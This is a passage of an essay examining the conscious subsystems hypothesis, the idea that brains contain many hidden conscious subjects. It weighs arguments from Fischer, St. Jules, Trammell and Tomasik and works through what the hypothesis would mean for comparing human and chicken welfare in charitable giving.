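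Some kinds of suffering seem especially unlikely to occur in many subsystems at once. To feel the pain of rejection, you need some grasp of who rejected you and what you have lost. Fischer and colleagues expect that such high-level representations are either few at any one time or accessible to the reporting subject. They cite evidence that physical pain depends on brain regions similar to those involved in social pain and in empathy for others' pain, so it may need high-level representations too. This evidence is suggestive, but a single brain region can contain many circuits with different functions.

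Suppose physical pain can be multiplied across a brain's conscious subsystems but social pain can't. A widow's grief might then occur once in her brain while the ache in her feet occurs in a million subsystems. Unless each of those aches is tiny, together they matter more than her grief. Rethink Priorities finds this counterintuitive but admits that it may simply follow from the hypothesis. Our discomfort with the result is weak evidence about how many minds a brain contains.

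Rethink Priorities thinks the extra neurons in a large brain more plausibly let an animal make finer distinctions, recognize more categories and combine more inputs. They may also pass the results to more neurons. An animal that can tell apart a hundred faces needs more neurons than one that can tell apart ten, but it doesn't need ten animals' worth of visual experience. Unless pain neurons are an exception, more of them would let an animal locate or classify an injury better without creating more subjects who suffer from it.

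### Whether a hidden subject could speak

Fischer and colleagues write that a technology allowing subsystems to report their conscious states could radically change the situation, but that we may never have one. A commenter named Richard replied that we already have one in Internal Family Systems therapy, a form of psychotherapy in which people learn to attend to different "parts" of themselves. He said that mindfulness meditation also reveals brain processes with their own pleasant and unpleasant experiences, which often conflict with what the conscious mind reports. In his view, thousands of people have observed and talked to these subsystems, and the ordinary "I" results from subsystems taking turns to speak.

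St. Jules answered that such reports have to pass through the larger system's attention and ability to report. He knew of no compelling evidence that a subsystem could bypass them, and he wasn't sure what that would look like. Perhaps meditation creates new kinds of accessible experience instead of revealing hidden ones. A person might have several personalities or subagents, but these may be conscious only when the larger system accesses them.

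People can find the therapy useful without thinking of the parts as little people. The LessWrong essay *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model* treats them more like learning agents, which try to achieve or prevent things by sending different objects to consciousness and learn from the results. Parts called firefighters, for example, act to stop pain when triggered. On this account, the parts influence what the person experiences but need not have experiences themselves.

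St. Jules's reply weakens Richard's evidence, but it also implies that a hidden subject would stay silent whether or not it suffered. Split-brain patients come closer to what Richard wanted because their right hemisphere can answer by drawing, but they are evidence for at most two subjects.

### One larger mind

A bigger brain could matter more even if it contains only one subject. Shulman may hold a pixel-like view of experience, on which each edge or color that a brain detects could add some visual experience. Fischer and colleagues answer that, under hedonism, only the pleasant or unpleasant components of experience have value. They expect those components to be relatively few and tied to high-level features of experience, so most of the edges and colors wouldn't add value.

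In *Experience size* (2024), the economist Philip Trammell developed a different version of the idea. He defines an experience as everything one subject feels at once, including sights, sounds and sensations throughout the body. These fill what some philosophers call a phenomenal field. Trammell argues that one subject's field can be larger than another's, and that an equally intense feeling spread over a larger field adds more to welfare or takes more away.

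Trammell's simplest example is a woman who is blind in one eye. If an operation restores its sight, her visual field grows, and the things she could already see don't shrink. Pain seems to work in a similar way. Two aching arms are worse than one, even if neither hurts more than the single arm did, though Trammell allows that they might be only 1.5 times as bad rather than twice as bad. A fly might feel depressed "from head to toe" just as intensely as a person does, but the feeling would fill a smaller field.

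Trammell contrasts his view with Fischer's by imagining a split-brain patient in an ice bath. Both accept that the operation leaves two streams of experience, each feeling one side of the body. On Trammell's account of their conversations, Fischer thinks each stream has nearly the original capacity for welfare, say 0.99 of it, so the bath is 1.98 times as bad as for someone with an intact brain. Trammell thinks each experience is only about half as large, so the bath is about 0.99 times as bad in total.

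He finds it suspicious that a single cut to a brain could nearly double the amount of suffering. If cutting a brain into smaller working brains kept adding value, the total would rise and then drop to zero once only loose neurons remained. He finds it more natural for welfare capacity to grow faster than the number of neurons. He also concedes that people may care less about insects simply because they favor minds like their own.

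Trammell's view doesn't require a single hidden subject, so most of the objections to Conscious Subsystems don't apply to it. St. Jules argued in the comments that some still do. He said there is no scientific evidence for many accessible pleasant or unpleasant components at once, and that a brain that already represents where an injury is would waste resources by representing the location again in the unpleasantness. He added that the overlap between physical and social pain suggests a shared mechanism that doesn't depend on location, since the pain of rejection may not be anywhere in the body.

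Trammell replied that we don't need scientific evidence to know that one hand can hurt while the other doesn't. Feeling pain in the burning hand also seems more useful than a general sense that things have become worse. He allowed that social pains may have no location, since he claims that located feelings are part of welfare, not all of it.

St. Jules agreed that located pain is not an illusion, but he divided pain into three components. The sensory component is spread over the body like a field. The affective component is the unpleasantness itself, and he thinks it is probably not like a field, though he considers the question unsettled. The motivational component includes pain's pull on attention toward the injury. This pull could direct someone to the burning hand without any separate unpleasantness located there.

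Introspection can't easily settle whether unpleasantness is spread across the sensory field. Two aching arms would be worse than one whether the unpleasantness is spread over both arms or the second ache just makes a single overall feeling more unpleasant. But the answer matters for comparisons between species. If unpleasantness isn't spread out, a large sensory field doesn't increase a person's capacity for suffering, and a small animal's single feeling might be just as bad as a person's.

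Another commenter, Camille, doubted that a deaf person's welfare counts for less than a hearing person's, which a simple reading of Trammell's view might imply. She wrote that people with fewer senses seem to experience the rest more intensely. Trammell agreed that the brain often rewires itself to give the remaining senses more attention, and said that deaf people might have a greater capacity for welfare than hearing people. For the same reason, he restricts his example of an amputee with a smaller field to someone whose brain hasn't yet adjusted.

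St. Jules was more sympathetic to the idea that attention has a size. The number of things an animal can distinguish within its attention might rise with its neuron count, perhaps proportionally, though he expected diminishing returns. He also gave substantial weight to the possibility that extra neurons don't matter at all once an animal has the right kind of attention. Trammell compared this to a spotlight on a wall. Once red dots fill the lit area, more dots in the shadows add little redness. If human attention works like that, putting a person's last dry arm into the ice bath would hardly make things worse, but Trammell thought he would still mind quite a lot.

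## What it would change in comparisons between species

Anyone convinced by these objections will give the conscious subsystems hypothesis a low credence, but even a low credence could change the decisions of a risk-neutral expected utility maximizer. Fischer and colleagues therefore worked out what several low credences would imply.

### Expected numbers of subjects

Their footnotes use this formula:

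expected subjects = p × (neurons in the brain ÷ neurons per subsystem) + (1 − p)

Here p is the probability that all the hypothesis's assumptions are true, in which case the brain divides into non-overlapping conscious subsystems of the chosen size. Otherwise the brain has one subject, which accounts for the 1 − p at the end.

In the first case, a donor gives the isolation and nesting premises credences of 0.2 each, so p is 0.04. The other two cases use much smaller subsystems of 10,000 neurons, which is more than some adult insects have. They also require a credence that such small subsystems are conscious. If all three credences are 0.05, p is 0.000125, and if all three are 0.2, p is 0.008.

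| p | Neurons per subsystem | Expected subjects, human | Expected subjects, chicken | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 220 million | 17 | 1 | 17 |
| 0.000125 | 10,000 | 1,076 | 3.75 | 287 |
| 0.008 | 10,000 | 68,801 | 177 | 389 |

The p in the second row is 320 times lower than in the first, but the ratio is 17 times higher. When subsystems are small, a brain could contain so many that even a low p adds enough expected subjects to make the one ordinary subject hardly matter. Each total is then roughly p times the number of subsystems, so dividing one total by the other cancels p and leaves the ratio of neuron counts, about 391.

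A skeptic would have to lower p a great deal to avoid this result. With 10,000-neuron subsystems, the ratio is still about 196 when p is 1 in 22,000, and it falls to about 9 when p is 1 in a million.

Multiplying the credences also assumes that the premises are independent. Tononi's theory makes the isolation premise more likely but rules out nesting, so someone who favors the theory should set p below the product.

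### Which value to hold fixed

These ratios treat a chicken as the unit of value. The same beliefs give a very different answer if a human is the unit. In the first case, the donor thinks there is a 4 percent chance that a human is worth 400 chickens and a 96 percent chance that they are equal. Measured in chickens, a human is worth 0.04 × 400 + 0.96 = 16.96. Measured in humans, a chicken is worth 0.04 ÷ 400 + 0.96 = 0.9601, which makes a human worth about 1.04 chickens.

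This is a version of the two envelopes problem. You hold one of two envelopes and know that one contains twice as much money as the other. If yours contains $10, the other contains $5 or $20, for an average of $12.50, so it seems you should swap. But the same reasoning would apply if you held the other envelope.

St. Jules argues that in comparisons between species we should usually hold human value fixed, because we know how bad suffering is from our own experience. Learning that a brain has 86 billion neurons instead of 100 billion doesn't make a toothache matter less. Theories of consciousness try to explain that experience, and we then ask how much of it chickens have. He compares this to discovering that ice is water, which would mean the world has more water than we thought but wouldn't change the value of liquid water.

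That seems to favor the 1.04 figure. For conscious subsystems, however, St. Jules would hold fixed only the value of the welfare that a person can access and report. Our sense of how much human suffering matters comes from the reporting subject, so any hidden subjects would add to the total. If a chicken's one subject matters as much as a person's reporting subject, the ratio is 17 again. To get 1.04, you would have to believe that your own toothache would matter one four-hundredth as much if you found 399 other subjects suffering in your head. That is hard to accept, so changing the unit does little to strengthen the case for chickens.

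### Minds that share neurons

The formula assumes that subsystems don't overlap, an assumption Roelofs called unmotivated. If the brain without one neuron, Fred, is conscious, then so is the brain without any other single neuron, and a person would have 86 billion minds that each lack one cell. St. Jules agrees that the brain without Fred is conscious, but he thinks that including both it and the whole brain would be double counting.

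Without some rule against double counting, the numbers can grow absurdly fast. Ten parts can form 1,023 combinations, while twenty can form 1,048,575. If every combination were a mind, doubling the size of a brain would multiply its minds by about a thousand. St. Jules warns that even a small credence in sufficiently fast growth could give a single whale more expected moral weight than all living humans. He suggests several rules to prevent this:

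- If A1 and A2 are both conscious and so is the larger system A1+A2, count any two of the three.
- Group subsystems that overlap heavily, using an arbitrary cutoff, and count one from each group.
- Let each neuron help pick out only one subsystem, even if it belongs to several.

A donor would then use the largest count that the chosen rules allow. St. Jules expects this count to grow at most roughly in proportion to the number of neurons. He treats the choice of rules as partly moral and admits that the intuitions behind them may already depend on the assumption that brains don't differ hugely in their number of subjects.

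The first rule also doesn't determine how much suffering there is. Suppose A1 and the whole brain are in pain, but A2 isn't. Counting A1 and the whole brain gives two sufferers, while counting A1 and A2 gives one.

A more promising approach is to count experiences instead of subjects. In a talk based on a joint project with Roelofs, *Artificial Sentience and the Ethics of Connected Minds*, the philosopher Jeff Sebo asks whether a single pleasure shared by two minds counts as one unit of pleasure or two. He leans toward one, though he adds that each mind might take further pleasure in having it. On this view, the brain without Fred adds almost nothing, because it shares nearly all its experiences with the whole brain. A small circuit with a pain of its own would still add to the total, so counting experiences removes near-duplicates but doesn't rule out the hidden sufferers that could make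 humans count hundreds of times more.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson use a thought experiment to show how the number of subjects could be indeterminate. They imagine two aliens whose brains share a little tissue. If each has a million experiences of its own and they share only the faint sound of a distant motor, they seem to be two subjects. If they instead share a million experiences and differ only in whether a green or a red dot is visible, they seem to be one slightly disunified subject. As the first case gradually turns into the second, there should be a stage with neither clearly one subject nor clearly two. Choosing a number in the middle may not help either, since a system somewhere between 1 and 201 subjects need not resemble 101 people.

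Tomasik goes further in Reducing Suffering's *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation*. He thinks every subsystem of the universe is conscious to some degree and that we draw boundaries between minds for convenience. On this view, deciding which systems to count is "maximally problematic." If he is right, a donor could not determine which ratio to use from any discovery about the brain.

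### Whether the parts suffer with the whole

Even if we knew how many conscious subjects a brain contains, the number would matter to a donor only if the donation changed how those subjects felt. Fischer and colleagues point out that if we can't tell whether relieving an animal's pain helps or harms its subsystems, the possible benefits and harms to them cancel out in expectation, however many there are.

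A subsystem's feelings may not match the whole animal's. If they have no effect on the animal's behavior, natural selection can't bring them into line with the animal's own. But some neurons may help produce unpleasant feelings but not pleasant ones, and a subsystem containing those neurons seems more likely to suffer when the whole animal does. Fischer and colleagues leave open how large a discount this uncertainty calls for.

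In an essay on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik illustrates the problem by imagining a human brain made up of a million "insects," each with 100,000 neurons. On average, 100,000 of them are suffering at any moment. A punch in the face raises that number to 200,000 and leaves the rest unaffected, so it adds only 100,000 sufferers in a brain with a million subsystems.

Lifetime suffering works differently in his example, because the total rises in proportion to the number of subsystems. Over ten minutes, the brain contains a million insect-minutes of suffering, while a real insect that suffers a tenth of the time has one.

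Tomasik suggests that suffering from an injury rises more slowly than the number of subsystems, as that number to the power of 5/6. His single example, in which an injury affects 100,000 of a million subsystems, can't establish this, because it also fits a constant share of a tenth. If an injury added suffering in a tenth of the subsystems in every brain, it would add 220 sufferers in a chicken and 86,000 in a human, and the ratio would still be 391. The comparison would shift toward chickens only if the affected share fell as brains got larger. Tomasik cautions against taking the example too seriously, and he cares more about a real insect than about a piece of human brain with as many neurons.

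His distinction still matters for the choice between helping hens and buying bed nets. Cage-free campaigns mainly change how hens feel, while bed nets mainly keep people alive. Saving a person's life also prolongs the lives of all the subsystems in their brain, including those that are suffering. A donor can't assume that the subsystems make saving a life more valuable without knowing whether the pleasure of some makes up for the suffering of others.

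### Hens against bed nets

Even if the subsystems feel better when the whole animal does, Fischer and colleagues still expect donors focused on the near term to do more good by helping chickens, because campaigns that persuade companies to stop using cages can help many hens for little money. Open Philanthropy once estimated that these campaigns do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as top global health charities if a year of chicken life counts as much as a year of human life. A 2020 model gives 30,000 to 45,000 times, and a 2022 model gives about 5,000 times, though Fischer and colleagues neither investigated nor endorsed these two models.

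Chickens would have subsystems too, so if subsystems rise in proportion to neurons, the hypothesis would divide these figures by at most about 391. The campaigns would still be 13 to 115 times better. But if the lowest estimate is ten times too high, they would be only about 1.3 times better (500 divided by 391), which is a thin margin for such uncertain estimates.

A further discount for less intense feelings in chickens would erase the margin of 500 over 391. Rethink Priorities later published a median welfare range of 0.332 for chickens, which already allows for the possibility that they feel nothing good or bad. Multiplying 500 by 0.332 gives 166.

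Fischer and colleagues' view of subsystems suggests that multiplying an animal's welfare range by its number of subsystems counts the difference between species twice. If small subsystems vastly outnumber the reporting subject, most of an animal's welfare is probably in them. For the reporting subject to have most of the welfare in a human brain, its feelings would need to be about 8.6 million times as intense as a subsystem's. Fischer and colleagues also see no reason why 10,000 neurons in a person should feel more than 10,000 in a hen. The number of subsystems would then largely replace the welfare range.

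Their case for chickens depends more heavily on the assumption of proportional growth. In a comment on Brobin's *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project* (2026), Vasco Grilo, who built the model behind the lowest estimate, raised the number of neurons to powers from 0 to 2, a range that covers the best guesses he considers reasonable. An exponent of 0 makes humans and chickens equal, 1 gives a human-to-chicken ratio of 391, and 2 gives about 153,000.

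The campaigns break even with top charities at an exponent of about 1.4 under the lowest estimate and 1.8 under the highest. If the lowest estimate is ten times too high, the break-even exponent falls to 1.04. For someone who holds a chicken's value fixed, a 5 percent credence in an exponent of 2 adds more than 7,600 to the expected ratio of human to chicken value. That is enough to favor the charities under the lowest estimate, even without the tenfold reduction. The rules for overlapping minds could therefore determine where a risk-neutral donor gives.

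### Mites and ants

Such a donor may not end up funding bed nets either. Theories that imply small parts of a human brain are conscious also tend to imply that very small animals are. Fischer and colleagues point to the 1.5 to 2.5 million mites on an average human body, which together have about 1 percent as many neurons as a human brain. They suggest that the expected number of conscious systems on the body might be within a factor of ten of the number inside the brain.

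This works only if a mite is more likely to be conscious than a piece of brain of the same size. If there were 2 million mites, each would have about 430 neurons. A human brain could be divided into 200 million pieces that size, a hundred for every mite. But mites are better candidates for consciousness in one respect, because each one controls a whole body, and the functionalist objections to conscious brain pieces don't apply to it in the same way.

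The point is stronger for ants. Fischer and colleagues cite an estimate of 20 quadrillion ants alive at any moment, or about 2.5 million for each living person. A human brain would contain 8.6 million subsystems of 10,000 neurons. If each ant contained four such subsystems, ants would have more of them in total than humans. Donors would still need a way to help ants, so Fischer and colleagues recommend putting much more into research on the welfare of small invertebrates. How much to spend on helping them would depend on the findings.

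The same problem can arise without hidden subjects. According to *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants*, the assumptions behind Rethink Priorities' main welfare ranges imply that effects on nematodes, which are tiny worms, are much larger than effects on humans, and that effects on microorganisms are larger still. As the post's author understands him, Fischer doesn't think the method applies to silkworms or to organisms that are equally simple or simpler.

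Donors can keep tiny animals from dominating their calculations if they give up risk-neutral expected utility maximization, for example by capping how much value any outcome can have. Fischer and colleagues expect such alternatives to give similar or less weight to Conscious Subsystems too. It would be inconsistent to count tiny chances of huge numbers when they favor people but not when they favor ants.

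Fischer and colleagues also note that the hypothesis could strengthen the case for work on the long-term future if most of that future's value lies in digital minds with conscious subsystems.

### Fragile credences

Fischer and colleagues also argue that credences about conscious subsystems could easily change in response to a new argument. Someone could propose the opposite hypothesis, that small brains have the most intense feelings because they have fewer mental resources for softening them. Suppose a donor gives a 4 percent credence to humans having 400 times as much welfare as chickens and another 4 percent to the reverse. If the value of an ordinary subject is held fixed, the two species have equal expected welfare. If the donor then doubles the second credence, a chicken's expected welfare is about twice a human's.

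Tomasik's essay mentions an extreme version of the opposite hypothesis, in which a system that could only be in pain or not in pain might suffer enormously because pain would fill half of its possible states. He doubts this, since it would make a trivial failure in a simple circuit comparable to the worst thing that can happen to an animal. His objection is a good one, and it limits the argument from opposites, because being able to state an opposite hypothesis doesn't make it equally likely.

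Fischer and colleagues recommend treating different types of brains roughly equally while waiting for evidence, or at least strictly limiting the resources that depend on the hypothesis. Constantly changing plans would hurt charities, which need time to build up staff and momentum. This is a strong reason for caution if better evidence is coming, but a weaker one if, as they fear, it never comes, because a donor who must choose now still has to give the hypothesis some weight.

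Rethink Priorities gave the conscious subsystems hypothesis no weight in its published welfare ranges. It called the hypothesis highly controversial and said it wanted empirical evidence to drive the results. The omission could matter a great deal. If expected subsystem counts replaced the welfare ranges, the chicken's median of 0.332 would become 0.06 if humans had 17 times as many expected subsystems as chickens, or 0.0026 if they had 389 times as many. Both figures fall between the published 5th and 95th percentiles of 0.002 and 0.869, the second only just.

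A commenter on the EA Forum argued that the estimates should reflect uncertainty about philosophical hypotheses, because evidence about brains and behavior can't settle how one animal's suffering compares with another's. Fischer answered that some hypotheses are much more closely tied to evidence than others. He compared Conscious Subsystems to panpsychism, which nobody can rule out but he thinks people believe for philosophical reasons. He agreed that an estimate covering every hypothesis would be worthwhile, but said this wasn't the project's aim and that it was hard to know which version of Conscious Subsystems to include.

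The commenter conceded that the hypothesis may be more speculative because it adds many minds that nobody can verify. That justifies a low credence, but leaving the hypothesis out has the same effect as giving it a credence of zero, so the published ranges are best read as conditional on each animal having one subject.

Replying to Brobin in June 2026, Fischer called the project's models "toy models" and agreed that people should have low confidence in them, but said the same of the alternatives. He also defended minimizing differences between species when researchers can't justify them. The exchange doesn't mention conscious subsystems, but by that standard the estimates would still leave out a several-hundredfold difference based on minds that nobody can detect.
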